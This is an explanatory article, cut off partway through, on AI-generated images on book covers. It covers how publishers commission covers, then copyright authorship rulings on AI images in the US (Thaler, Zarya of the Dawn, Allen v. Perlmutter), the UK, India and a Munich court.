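# AI-Generated Art in Commercial Publishing: Authorship, Disclosure and Illustrators' Work

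## How does a book get its cover, and where do AI images come in?

AI-generated art in commercial publishing means pictures that a generative AI model produced and that a publisher or self-publishing author used on or inside a book for sale. The model is trained on a very large number of existing images and turns a prompt, usually a written description, into a new image. These pictures began to appear on commercial book covers in 2022, when tools such as Midjourney and DALL-E became widely available. Since then, readers have spotted them on covers from large publishers, sometimes before the publisher or author knew they were AI-generated.

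The disputes that followed concern who owns such a picture, who has to disclose it, whether contracts can keep it out, and whether illustrators are losing work to it. They are easier to follow if you know roughly how an ordinary cover is produced and how many people other than its maker handle the picture.

### From brief to print

Large publishers start work on a book's cover before the text is finished. The fantasy authors who write together as Ilona Andrews compare the process to a conveyor belt that splits into three, for editing, production and marketing, and rejoins at the release date (*Why Does Traditional Publishing Take So Long?*, 2026). In their account, the publisher commissions the cover at the start of the production belt, when the first draft has only just reached the editor. The cover then takes months, and a delay on any belt endangers the release date.

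*The Ins and Outs of Cover Design* (Ramondo, 2019) describes the process as a creative director at Penguin Random House sees it. Ten to thirty people from marketing, publicity, editorial and art attend a weekly cover meeting. The editor pitches the new book and shows covers of similar titles. The art staff then decide whether to make the cover in-house or hire a freelance illustrator, photographer, letterer or designer. A designer brings four to ten concepts back to the meeting and shows each one both large and at thumbnail size, because many buyers will first see the book on a phone. Revisions continue until the meeting agrees. The author and the author's agent see the cover only after that, followed by the sales staff, whose reaction can restart the process.

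The process is much the same in London. In *How do you design a book cover?*, Marianne, a junior designer at the publisher Transworld, wrote that the art director hands out each month's briefs and the managing director sits in on the cover meeting. Once the front is settled, the designer adds the spine, back cover and endpapers and passes everything to the production team. Marianne could be working on around seven covers at once.

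A hired illustrator sees less of this. *The Book Cover* (Davies and Brazell, 2018) tells newcomers to expect a written brief more often than the book itself, and to settle the fee, the rights and the cancellation terms before drawing anything. The illustrator sends thumbnail sketches, develops one or more into roughs with the art editor, and waits while several people, including marketing staff, choose. Most illustrators deliver the final artwork as a digital file, since the publisher may still want changes. Painting by hand left more physical drafts. In *The Anatomy of a Painted Book Cover*, Mattingly (2026) recalled reading the manuscript twice, drawing a pile of pencil thumbnails and making small colour studies in gouache before starting the final painting. Digital artists also make drafts and layered files, but a publisher sees them only if it asks.

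Authors have less say over their covers than readers tend to assume. King, an established crime novelist, first sees a cover when the art department sends preliminary designs based on a brief synopsis (*The Public Face of Mary Russell's Ghost*, 2026). Under the Authors Guild's *Model Trade Book Contract*, a template from the US writers' organisation, the jacket is "as Publisher determines", subject to a separate clause on AI artwork. Some contracts give the author approval of the cover and others only consultation, according to *Contracts in Publishing*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The publisher keeps the final responsibility either way, and large retailers may get a veto in practice.

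Every check in these accounts concerns whether the cover suits the book and will sell it. Nobody asks how the picture was made, though in 2018 or 2019 there was little reason to.

### Copyright in outline

Whoever creates an original work initially owns its copyright, which begins as soon as they fix the work in a lasting form, such as a canvas or a saved file. According to the US Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, only the owner may copy the work, make new works derived from it, distribute copies and display it in public, subject to exceptions such as fair use. The owner of a cover painting can therefore stop a rival publisher from printing it or a shop from selling it on mugs, or charge either of them for permission. When an employee makes the work as part of the job, the employer owns the copyright, so a publisher owns the copyright in what its staff designers draw for their jobs.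 US law also requires a human author, which causes most of the legal trouble with AI images.

The protection covers the particular picture but not the idea behind it, so anyone may paint another astronaut at the edge of another black pit. The British Copyright Council's *Illustrations* says that an illustrator has no copyright in a style, however distinctive, although copying a substantial part of an image can infringe.

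### Commission or stock licence

A publisher that wants a picture can commission a new one, for an agreed fee and agreed uses, or pay to use an existing one. Illustrators generally keep the copyright in commissioned work and license the client to use the picture in a defined way, for a defined time and in a defined territory. Creative Boom, a magazine for the creative industries, says the two sides should also settle exclusivity, and notes that illustrators can earn again each time someone reuses a licensed picture. Terms for US book covers are fairly generous to artists. According to a reply to a reader's question on the illustrators' blog Muddy Colors, a major publisher typically buys the right to be first to print the picture, on one title and in one language. It can put the art on posters for that book, but has to pay again for a German edition.

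An assignment transfers the copyright itself, so the client can reuse the picture forever without paying again, and it ought to cost far more than a licence. One illustrator who answered a survey for Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* said that full copyright "basically triples the final fee", but admitted to often charging less than the rights were worth. The Association of Illustrators complains in *Keep Your Copyright* that clients increasingly put assignments into their contracts. Licences and assignments both require the artist to hold a copyright, so a publisher that unknowingly buys an AI image may be paying for rights that do not exist.

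The alternative is a stock image, a ready-made picture from an online library. Under Adobe's (2020) terms for its library, Adobe Stock, a standard licence is perpetual and worldwide, allows up to 500,000 uses and transfers no ownership. It is also non-exclusive, so another publisher can put the same picture on another book. Buyers may alter the pictures they license, and designers cut out figures, combine several pictures and add type. *Tor AI Controversy*, a report in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, quotes the novelist John Scalzi calling this "a common enough practice" and includes his statement that a recent cover of his own had involved it.

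Reliable figures for cover fees are scarce, and those available measure somewhat different things. The best source with a date is Reedsy's *Book Cover Design Costs* (2025), which draws on more than 9,600 cover projects that year on a marketplace where authors hire freelancers. The average project cost $880, and most cost between $625 and $1,250. Those prices usually cover the whole design, including lettering. Publishers pay illustrators more, even though the publisher's own designer often does the lettering. The best guide to those fees is an undated list of approximate rates by the artist Karla Ortiz, which Muddy Colors reposted. Draft2Digital's *How Much Does a Book Cover Design Cost?* gives prices at the low end of the market, for authors who publish themselves.

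| What the buyer gets | Usual price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration for a publisher's printed book | $3,000–4,000, with a range of $1,500–6,000 | Muddy Colors |
| Freelance cover with original illustration | $900–1,500 or more | Reedsy |
| Freelance cover built from photographs and type | $700–800 | Reedsy |
| Low-cost custom cover | $50–300 | Draft2Digital |
| Ready-made cover with the author's title added | $69–149 for most | Draft2Digital |

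These prices vary a lot by genre. Fantasy covers on Reedsy had a median price of $910 but an average of $1,760, because some authors pay for pictures of things that have never been photographed, such as dragons or imaginary castles. Generated images would therefore save the most money in fantasy and related genres, which may be part of why so much of the argument about them has taken place there.

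### Who pays and who decides

A large publisher pays for the cover and decides on it through the chain of meetings described above. Money is rarely the only constraint, and the sales team also passes on what the big bookselling chains want. In a profile by the lifestyle site Brit + Co, an art director named Nassner says the requirements of Barnes & Noble and Target shape the design from the start.

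A small press follows a shorter version of this process. Publishers without in-house art staff rely on freelance designers, according to the Australian Society of Authors. An editor or owner may well brief the designer directly. Fewer people see the picture before it goes to print, and the press is less able to afford to replace it.

Self-publishing authors commission the cover, direct its design and sell the book themselves. No contract with a publisher limits their choice of picture, and they pay all the costs, often before the book has earned anything. They compare an AI image with a $100 ready-made cover, whereas a large publisher compares it with a $3,500 painting or a stock licence.

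### How an image model makes a picture

Most text-to-image models in use in 2022, including Stable Diffusion, work by removing noise, or random speckle, from an image. Developers collect captioned images, sometimes billions, mostly from the web. During training, software adds noise to each image, and a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) estimates the added noise from the noisy image and its caption. The software then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough training, the network can start with pure noise and a prompt, then estimate and subtract noise a few dozen times until it produces an image that matches the prompt. The finished model doesn't store its training images as files to copy from, but researchers have extracted near copies of some of them, mainly ones that appeared many times in the data.

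Developers train image models on illustrators' published work, usually without asking, as Locus reported. This troubles illustrators partly because the models can do similar work. A model trained on thousands of fantasy covers can produce another in minutes, sometimes in the recognisable style of a living painter, and style is largely what an art director hires an illustrator for. Copyright does not protect style, so illustrators usually cannot object to a new picture merely because it looks like theirs. They have a stronger legal complaint against the model's developer, for copying their work during training. *Artificial Intelligence, Illustrators and Copyright*, from the illustration agency Folio Art, reports that the Association of Illustrators recommends written instructions that forbid training on an artwork. In a contract, such an instruction binds the client who signs it but does little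 to stop a company that collects pictures from the web.

Opinion in the trade varies. Sunandini Banerjee, who designs covers for Seagull Books in India, told The Hindu in 2023 that she did not mind AI companies adding her work to their data sets, but she feared that replacing designers would leave many creative workers without jobs.

### Four ways onto a cover

An AI-generated image can reach a book cover through a stock library, a designer's editing software, a commissioned artist who does not mention using AI, or an author's own prompt.

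The cover of Christopher Paolini's *Fractal Noise*, which Tor Books revealed in 2022, used an image licensed from a stock library that Tor said "may have been created by AI". The supply of AI stock images has grown enormously since. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reported, from a count by the photographer and blogger Robert Kneschke, that uploaders had added more than 300 million AI images to Adobe Stock in three years, while photographers had taken about twenty years to upload as many real photographs. These figures cover the images available, and the AI share of the images that buyers license could be quite different. Still, a designer who searches a stock library for a spaceship without filtering the results now has a fair chance of being shown an AI-generated image.

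Rules about AI are harder to apply to editing software. Designers' retouching programs now include generative tools, which can fill the gap left by a removed lamp post or extend a sky to make room for the title. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that 57.6% of US photo professionals made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting background elements, and 50% made substantial use of it to combine images. Adobe sells such tools, and its respondents were photographers and retouchers, so the rate among cover designers may be lower. Even so, a ban on "any AI" would now prohibit a good deal of routine retouching on covers that everyone involved considers human work.

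Publishers find undisclosed AI use hardest to catch when it comes from an artist they hired, because a commission is supposed to be the safe option. *Generative AI on This Crown's Cover* (Andrews, 2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which Tor commissioned a cover under a contract that forbade AI and received what looked like a typical preliminary sketch. A sketch used to be decent evidence that a person had worked towards the final picture, but it is now much weaker evidence because image models can produce a plausible sketch as easily as a finished painting.

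When self-publishing authors generate their own covers, the only people they might deceive are readers. The method is attractive partly because it is quick. Journalists at The Hindu used DALL-E and the layout tool Canva to make covers for *Dracula* and Edward Said's *Orientalism* in less than two hours total. Banerjee found the *Dracula* cover generic and the *Orientalism* one terrible, but hers was one opinion, she knew the covers were AI-made, and the image models of 2023 were much weaker than today's. A generic cover may not put off an author whose alternative is a $100 ready-made one that may resemble a dozen others on the same page of search results.

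## Who is the author of an AI-made image under US copyright law?

In the United States, probably no one owns the copyright in a picture that a self-publishing author generates from a prompt and puts on a cover. US copyright protects only what a human created. The US Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyright claims, treats a picture made from prompts alone as the work of a machine. People can still own the copyright in what they add to such a picture and in the way they arrange it with other material.

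Most of the rulings on this question are the Copyright Office's decisions on individual applications. The courts have settled only one dispute about the authorship of an AI image, which was easy because the applicant named a machine as the sole author. A harder dispute, in which a man claims that hundreds of prompts made him the author, has been before a federal court in Colorado since September 2024.

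Copyright does not depend on registration, but the owner of a US work generally has to apply for registration before suing a copier, and courts normally presume that a registered copyright is valid. If the Copyright Office refuses registration, the applicant can still sue and ask the court to disagree with the Office. A refusal therefore weakens the applicant's position in a lawsuit but doesn't settle who owns the picture.

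### A machine as the sole author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which by his account produced a picture without human help. The picture, which he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, shows train tracks leading into a portal, framed by what look like green and purple plants, according to PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026). In 2018 Thaler applied to register its copyright, listing the machine as author and himself as owner. On the form he described the picture as "created autonomously by machine". The US Copyright Office refused in 2019 and again in 2022 because no human had created the picture.

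Thaler sued, and in 2023 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal. Howell wrote that copyright had never extended to works made without "any guiding human hand" and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court Denies Artificial Intelligence Authorship Claim for Artwork Copyright*).

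The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) agreed in March 2025. Its judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976, which never defines "author" but contains many provisions that make sense only if authors are people. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. After an author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise some of the author's rights. Applicants for registration must give the author's nationality or country of residence and, if the author has died, the date of death. The judges concluded that every eligible work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being".

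The Artificial Inventor Project, which presents Thaler's side of the case on its website, argued that nothing in the Act rules out a non-human author and that corporations have counted as authors for more than a century. The point about corporations does little to help Thaler, because a company counts as the author of a picture when one of its employees drew it, so a person still made the work. The project also argued that protection would encourage people to develop creative AI systems and invest in distributing their output. That may be true, but it is a reason for Congress to amend the Act and is of little help in interpreting the present one.

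The ruling is narrower than many headlines suggested. As *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) explains, the judges did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. They also declined to consider Thaler's fallback argument, that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had given it up at the Copyright Office. Nor did they decide how much AI a human author may use, calling such disagreements "neither here nor there" when Thaler had named only a machine as the author.

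Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take the case in October 2025. The government filed its opposition in January 2026, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid*, and the justices declined the case on 2 March 2026. The D.C. Circuit's ruling therefore stands, though the Supreme Court has not addressed the question, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) points out. The ruling binds only the federal trial courts in Washington, D.C., but I expect other courts to follow it.

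Appeals courts had ruled against copyright claims for other non-human creators well before anyone made such a claim for AI. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit refused copyright to an artist's wildflower garden because it owed its form to nature. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that a monkey could not sue under the Copyright Act. The Ninth Circuit had also ruled in 1997 on a book that its believers attributed to celestial beings, holding that such a work needs some element of human creativity. It found enough in how people had chosen the questions and arranged the answers. Human selection and arrangement became important again when the Copyright Office considered an AI-illustrated comic.

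### A comic book with pictures nobody owns

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its pictures with Midjourney. The US Copyright Office registered the comic, then opened proceedings to cancel the registration after discovering how Kashtanova had made the pictures. Kashtanova described working by trial and error, with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts".

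Kashtanova had written the book's text, chosen its pictures and arranged both in panels on each page. In 2023 the Office decided that Kashtanova therefore owned the copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of the text and pictures. It found that the individual pictures had no human author, but accepted that Kashtanova's edits to particular images could count as human authorship if they were creative enough. It replaced the old registration with a narrower one.

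Anyone who reprinted a whole page of *Zarya* would be copying protected text and a protected layout. Printing a single picture from it on a T-shirt would probably not infringe copyright, unless Kashtanova's own edits were visible in the picture. A comic has dozens of pictures to choose and arrange, but a book cover often has only one, so protection for selection and arrangement is likely to be less useful for a cover.

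### 624 prompts and a missing disclaimer

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image of women in Victorian dress performing opera, won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Allen's copyright application, filed that September, named him as the sole author and did not mention the AI image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office learned from national press coverage of the win that he had used AI.

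In *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) described how he made the picture. He entered a prompt, waited about a minute for Midjourney to return four images, worked out which of his instructions had taken effect, and rewrote the prompt. He did this 624 times, which he estimated took 114 hours, assuming ten minutes of study per round. He then chose an image, enlarged it with Gigapixel, another AI tool, and reworked details in Photoshop.

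The Office's examiner asked Allen for his prompts. Allen gave only a general description of them, covering things like subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and period, and compared disclosing the wording to explaining a magic trick. The examiner accepted that Allen's later edits had added "new creative authorship" and offered to register the picture if Allen disclaimed the part Midjourney generated.

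A disclaimer is a statement in the application, often just a few words, that excludes some material from the claim. The Office asked for such statements long before generative AI existed. A translator has to disclaim the original novel, and a publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to an out-of-copyright novel has to disclaim the old text. Application forms from as early as 1909 asked what was new in a version of a work. Applicants don't have to disclaim amounts too small to matter (*de minimis*). The image Midjourney produced was far from *de minimis*, since the figures, poses, composition and lighting in Allen's finished picture were almost identical to it.

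Allen would not make the disclaimer, so the Office refused registration in December 2022, again in June 2023, and finally in September 2023, when its Review Board rejected his last appeal. The refusal does not rule out registering other pictures made with AI. Government lawyers told the court in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Allen could probably have registered the picture if he had limited his claim, and that the Office had by then registered thousands of works created using AI.

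Allen had reason to find the offer unattractive. He complained that an artist in Australia had copied the whole picture into another artwork, remarking that "as the IP never vested in Jason, no theft has occurred", and that an Etsy seller was offering reproductions. A limited registration might have helped somewhat against people who copied the finished picture, because they would also have copied his Photoshop work, but it would have been useless against someone who painted the same singers in the same poses in front of the same window.

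### Why the Office thinks prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its general position in the second part of its study *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025. About half of the more than 10,000 public comments it had received addressed whether AI output can be copyrighted. The great majority of those commenters agreed that material generated wholly by AI cannot, but they disagreed about output that a person had helped to shape. The Office concluded that existing law could handle these cases, and that prompts alone do not give users enough control to be the author of the output, given how the generally available tools then worked.

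The Copyright Office reasons that "a green owl-shaped pitcher" is only an idea, which copyright does not cover, and that many different pictures would fit it. Making one of those pictures requires choices about the shape of the beak, the shade of green and the direction of the light, and in the Office's view the person who typed the prompt has not made them.

The Office treats a prompt much as courts treat instructions to a hired artist. A collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts does not become its author. In one case the government cites, the Ninth Circuit held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the software. In another, the Eleventh Circuit held that a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the result was not an author of the drawings.

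A person can be the author of a work without making it by hand. The Third Circuit accepted that a man could be the author of a map that a printing firm put together for him, because he had directed its preparation in specific detail and the printers had not changed the substance of his expression. Authorship depends on whether the helper, human or mechanical, only transcribes the author's choices or also makes expressive choices. The Copyright Office places Midjourney in the second group.

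Under the January 2025 report, a person can get copyright in part of an AI image in three ways. The first is to supply creative work that remains visible in the output. If an illustrator uploads her own ink drawing and has a model colour it, her copyright in the output covers the parts of the drawing that are still visible. The second is to alter the output afterwards, for instance by repainting a face or adding a figure, if the changes are creative enough. The third is to select and arrange several pieces of generated material in a creative way, as Kashtanova did. In each case, copyright covers only the human contribution, and anyone can copy the rest.

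According to the Copyright Office, using AI to assist a person's creative work doesn't affect copyright. Using it to remove a lamp post from one's own photograph would presumably count as assistance, while generating the whole street would not. The Office decides case by case between those examples, which is reasonable but makes it hard for applicants to predict the outcome.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

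Allen sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter, in September 2024, and in August 2025 asked the court to rule in his favour without a trial. The law professor Edward Lee filed a supporting brief, arguing that the refusal conflicted with the Act and Supreme Court precedent and left too little room for new ways of creating. Lee noted that this was the first federal court to review the Office's test for a work that a person had created with prompts.

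Allen argued, in part, that copyright requires very little creativity. In *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that even a slight amount is enough. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reported Allen's contention that nobody could call a picture that had won a state art competition "garden variety". The government replied that the Office had never called it unoriginal. *Feist* also limits protection to the parts of a work that are original to the person claiming them, and the Office objected that most of this picture did not originate with Allen.

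Allen also relied on the labour involved. In the complaint he compared himself to a film director who asks a cameraman for 624 takes of a scene, and noted that the world record number of takes for a scene with dialogue was 148. I doubt the comparison helps him.

A cameraman makes his own expressive choices about framing and movement, and the Copyright Office says Midjourney did the same. Film companies usually avoid the problem by having everyone on the set sign over their rights. *Feist* does not help Allen either, because the Court also held in that case that hard work alone earns no copyright. The government went further and argued that Allen's 624 attempts count against him, since someone who controlled the result would not have needed so many.

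The government's evidence on users' control over the output came mainly from pictures Midjourney had made for other people. In the *Zarya* proceedings, the prompt "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy" had returned four different rabbits. Several had upright ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked miserable. In Midjourney's own user guide, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, colour and eyes. Kashtanova had asked for an elderly woman as a hologram aboard a *Star Trek* spaceship, and got a younger woman in a generic science fiction setting.

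The user guide was also useful to the government because in it Midjourney advised users to write short, simple prompts, told them that anything they left out would be "randomized", and warned that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

This evidence is good but a little one-sided, because most of the prompts were short and the government chose the examples. A prompt refined over hundreds of rounds might well have determined much more of the picture. Allen is in a weak position to argue this, however, because he never gave the Office his final prompt, so nobody can compare it with the image. His complaint describes detailed instructions about space helmets, the audience and the view through the window, but the court normally reviews only the material the Office had when it decided. Allen also concedes in the complaint that Midjourney sometimes left parts of his instructions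 out of the images entirely.

The two sides disagree about how much weight the judge should give the Office's opinion. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, and Allen wants the judge to decide the authorship question afresh. The government says that the legal standard is long settled, that the Office merely applied it to the facts, and that the judge may overturn such a decision only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under the government's view, Allen could lose even if the judge would have decided the application differently.

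### Cameras, accidents and the control test

Allen's best argument concerns photography. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court considered whether a photograph could have an author, given that a camera had made the image. It held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and evoked the expression he wanted.

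Allen and the government both rely on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*. Allen reads it as a rule that courts should look for the creative choices a person made and not deny him copyright because he used a machine. He says he made the same kinds of choices as Sarony when he prompted for period, costume, colour and setting. The government answers that Sarony physically arranged the things in front of the lens and the camera recorded that arrangement, whereas Allen named a style or a type of scene and the software worked out what it would look like.

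The government's distinction works well for a studio portrait but less well for most photographs. A tourist who snaps a street has arranged nothing, and a sports photographer may shoot twenty frames a second and keep the one that happens to be good. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* reports Allen's argument that courts have never refused photographers copyright for lack of "sufficient control" over the result. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* describes this as an accusation of a double standard.

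The government replies that photographers do not own everything in their pictures either. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), the First Circuit considered a news photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a church. It held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, the things they carried or the church against a bright blue sky. The Tenth Circuit, whose decisions bind the Colorado court, held in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) that copyright protects a photograph to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about matters such as pose, positioning, background and lighting.

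That answers the claim about ownership, but the Office still treats photographers and AI users differently. Photographers do not have to disclaim the sky. The government says applicants need not disclaim what is obvious, and anyone can tell that a photographer did not make the sky. Nobody can tell from Allen's picture which parts came from Midjourney. This is a sensible reason for asking AI users to say more, but it concerns accurate records and doesn't show that photographers have more control.

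Photographs and AI-generated images also vary for different reasons. Two people who put identical cameras in the same place at the same moment get nearly the same photograph, and differences between photographs come from the scene and the photographers' choices. If one person enters the same prompt twice, the software starts from different random noise and returns two different pictures. Much of the difference between them therefore comes from neither the user's choices nor anything the user saw. This seems a better argument for the Copyright Office's position than "control", which many photographers also lack.

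Art that relies on chance is a harder test. Jackson Pollock could not predict where each drip of paint would land, and a paper marbler never gets the same pattern twice, yet nobody seriously disputes that they are authors. Allen argued that luck has a long history in copyright and cited *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a case about engravings that reproduced old paintings. The Second Circuit said in that case that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could adopt the resulting variation and copyright it. Allen says he likewise adopted the image that Midjourney produced.

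The court did not need the remark for its decision, and later judges have described it as an aside. The government also reads it as covering only a person's own accidents. The engraver's hand made the slip, just as Pollock's arm threw the paint, whereas Allen chose among finished images he had not made. Allen conceded something close to this when he wrote that picking up a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

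The wildflower garden case is the closest to Allen's among those the government cites, because the artist had designed a layout and chosen the plants before natural forces took over, and still lost. The match is inexact because the Seventh Circuit also thought a garden was too changeable to count as a fixed work, which is not a problem for a saved image file.

One part of *Meshwerks* could help Allen. The Tenth Circuit wrote that courts judging originality should look only at the final product, not the process. The government quotes this to show that Allen's 114 hours of prompting are irrelevant. But the Office's own objection depends entirely on process, since an examiner who did not know how the picture was made would find nothing in it to object to. The government can reply that originality and authorship are separate questions, and that deciding who made something requires asking how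 it was made. That reply is probably right, though Allen can fairly complain that the government disregards his effort while counting his use of software against him.

The Office has the better case on Allen's picture, mostly because he withheld the prompts and the image came from an early tool. Its wider claim that prompting does not amount to authorship is weaker.

### Newer tools and the pending decision

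The government limited its argument to older tools, saying that the case does not concern models released from early 2025 onwards, some of which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Allen used version 2 of Midjourney, and the government told the court that nothing suggested his first 623 prompts had influenced how the software handled the last one. It also said he could only accept or reject a whole image at each stage. This is slightly overstated, since he also used a feature that generates variations on a chosen image with a similar style and composition.

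Someone making a cover today can ask for the lantern to move to the left, the coat to turn red and everything else to stay the same. The instructions are still only words, but changing one element at a time while keeping the rest of the picture looks more like a mapmaker directing printers than a customer commissioning a painting. The Copyright Office tied its January 2025 conclusion to the tools then generally available, which leaves it room to change its mind. *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, predicted that these questions would still be decided case by case for the foreseeable future, even if some tools offer more control.

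Allen filed his last brief on 27 February 2026, and the law firm McBrayer expected Judge William J. Martínez to rule in the second or third quarter of the year. The case was still pending on 7 July, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed. If Allen wins, he may not get his registration certificate straight away. The government argues that a court reviewing an agency in this way cannot order the Copyright Office to register a work and can only send the application back for reconsideration.

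## How do other countries answer the authorship question?

The Colorado court's decision on Jason Allen's picture will apply only in the United States, because copyright law is national. Under the Berne Convention, the treaty that links nearly all national copyright systems, each country generally protects foreign works under its own rules. A publisher that finds its cover on a pirated edition in London or Shanghai therefore has to rely on British or Chinese law, and a refusal by the US Copyright Office does not decide whether the cover is protected there.

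The same cover often goes on sale in several countries, and a publisher may offer the artwork to foreign publishers along with the translation rights. An AI-generated picture that anyone can copy in the United States may be under copyright in the United Kingdom. A designer who takes an AI image from the web, believing that nobody owns it, may therefore infringe somebody's copyright abroad. Japanese police have already acted against a man accused of putting someone else's AI image on a book.

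### The British rule for works without a human author

On paper, the United Kingdom has the most generous law for someone who makes a cover from a prompt. When a computer generates a work with no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The UK government said in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this will usually be the person who typed the prompt. The protection lasts 50 years from the work's creation.

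Parliament did have AI in mind. Lord Young, the minister responsible, called the bill the first copyright legislation in the world to deal with artificial intelligence, and said it would let people invest in such systems with confidence. But the expected output was mostly material such as weather maps and statistical data, which were expensive to produce in the 1980s. A generated cover costs almost nothing, so the government now doubts that anyone needs copyright as an incentive to make one.

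A claim under the section could also fail because it covers only original works. Since 1988 the courts have come to define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, one that expresses creative choices and a "personal touch". It is hard to see how a picture with no human author could meet that definition. The government thinks a court would probably not read the section as meaningless, because Parliament clearly intended it to have some effect, but admits that no case explains what an original work by a machine would look like. A publisher that sued over a purely generated cover might have to pay for the litigation that settles the question.

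The government asked in December 2024 whether to keep the rule, and said it would prefer to remove it unless someone produced evidence of its value. Fewer than half of the 11,520 responses addressed the question. Of those who answered it in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the protection, but the creative industries dominated the consultation and many people sent template answers. Only 34% answered a separate question about how removal would affect their own organisation, but 41% of those expected some harm, with many worrying that removal would cause confusion.

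AI companies' lack of enthusiasm for the rule is probably better evidence, since they were the most likely to defend it. OpenAI said removing the rule would not affect it because it claims no copyright in what its models produce. In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection, while continuing to monitor whether anyone uses it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood noted in *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright* that the government had set no timetable. By October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons committee on culture and media, was asking in a letter headed *AI and copyright* which minister was in charge of the issue (House of Commons, 2026).

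Section 9(3) therefore remains law for now. If Parliament repeals it, British copyright will still cover work that a person makes using AI as a tool, such as a photograph edited with AI. Courts would then have to decide whether prompting can ever be creative enough for copyright, a question that courts in the European Union already face.

### Thaler's picture in India

India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have provisions similar to the British one, but their courts have barely tested them. The most useful recent decision comes from India, where Stephen Thaler applied in 2022 to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the image that the US Copyright Office had refused to register. This time he named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the author.

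Indian law also gives such works an author, whoever "causes the work to be created". According to the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), Thaler said he had trained the system on photographs he took and on thesaurus entries and English sentences he had chosen, and that it then produced the picture without a prompt. In June 2026 the Registrar of Copyrights offered to let him list himself as author, but he would agree only if the register also recognised DABUS as the generator.

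The Registrar rejected the application on 31 August, but for a different reason than in Washington, where Thaler lost for lack of a human author. Thyagarajan reported in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that the Registrar accepted the picture as original and held that Thaler had caused its creation, because he had designed the system and determined how and on what it trained. The application failed because software is not a legal person and Thaler would not correct the form to name himself as the author.

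This helps a cover maker less than it helps Thaler. Someone who types a prompt into Midjourney did not design the system or choose its training pictures, so by the Registrar's reasoning the company behind the tool might have a better claim to have caused the picture. Goel, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, call the position of people who prompt AI systems undecided. Thaler has appealed, and the Delhi High Court will next hear the case in March 2027.

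### The European test and three logos in Munich

EU countries share a definition of a protected work, which the EU's Court of Justice has developed in its case law. The work must be its author's "own intellectual creation", meaning that it reflects the author's personality through free and creative choices. Choices dictated by technical requirements do not count. EU law has no special rule for works without a human author, so a picture that software made entirely on its own almost certainly has no copyright there.

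A Munich local court applied the definition to prompts in February 2026, in *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (AG München, 2026). The claimant had generated three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them onto another site. They had already argued about whether AI images could have copyright, and the claimant had told the acquaintance about the logos and warned that he would sue over copying. The judge suspected that they were litigating partly out of academic interest, but accepted that the dispute was also real.

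The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who chips at the stone, checks the result against the idea in his head and corrects it. The court agreed that prompting, including prompting in stages, could in principle lead to copyright. But the creative elements in the prompts had to dominate the picture so strongly that the whole counted as the user's own original creation, and the claimant had to prove this.

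None of the logos passed. For the first, a laptop with a law book floating in front of it, the claimant wrote a two-line request for something simple but unusual. For the second, an envelope in front of a building with columns, he wrote and tested a 1,700-character prompt. Most of it was general, and it left many decisions to the software, such as which colours to add to navy blue "if you deem them a good fit". One line asked for a design "with clear evidence of creative interpretation", which the claimant had to supply himself. The court compared the prompt to a written order to a human designer, much as the US Copyright Office does.

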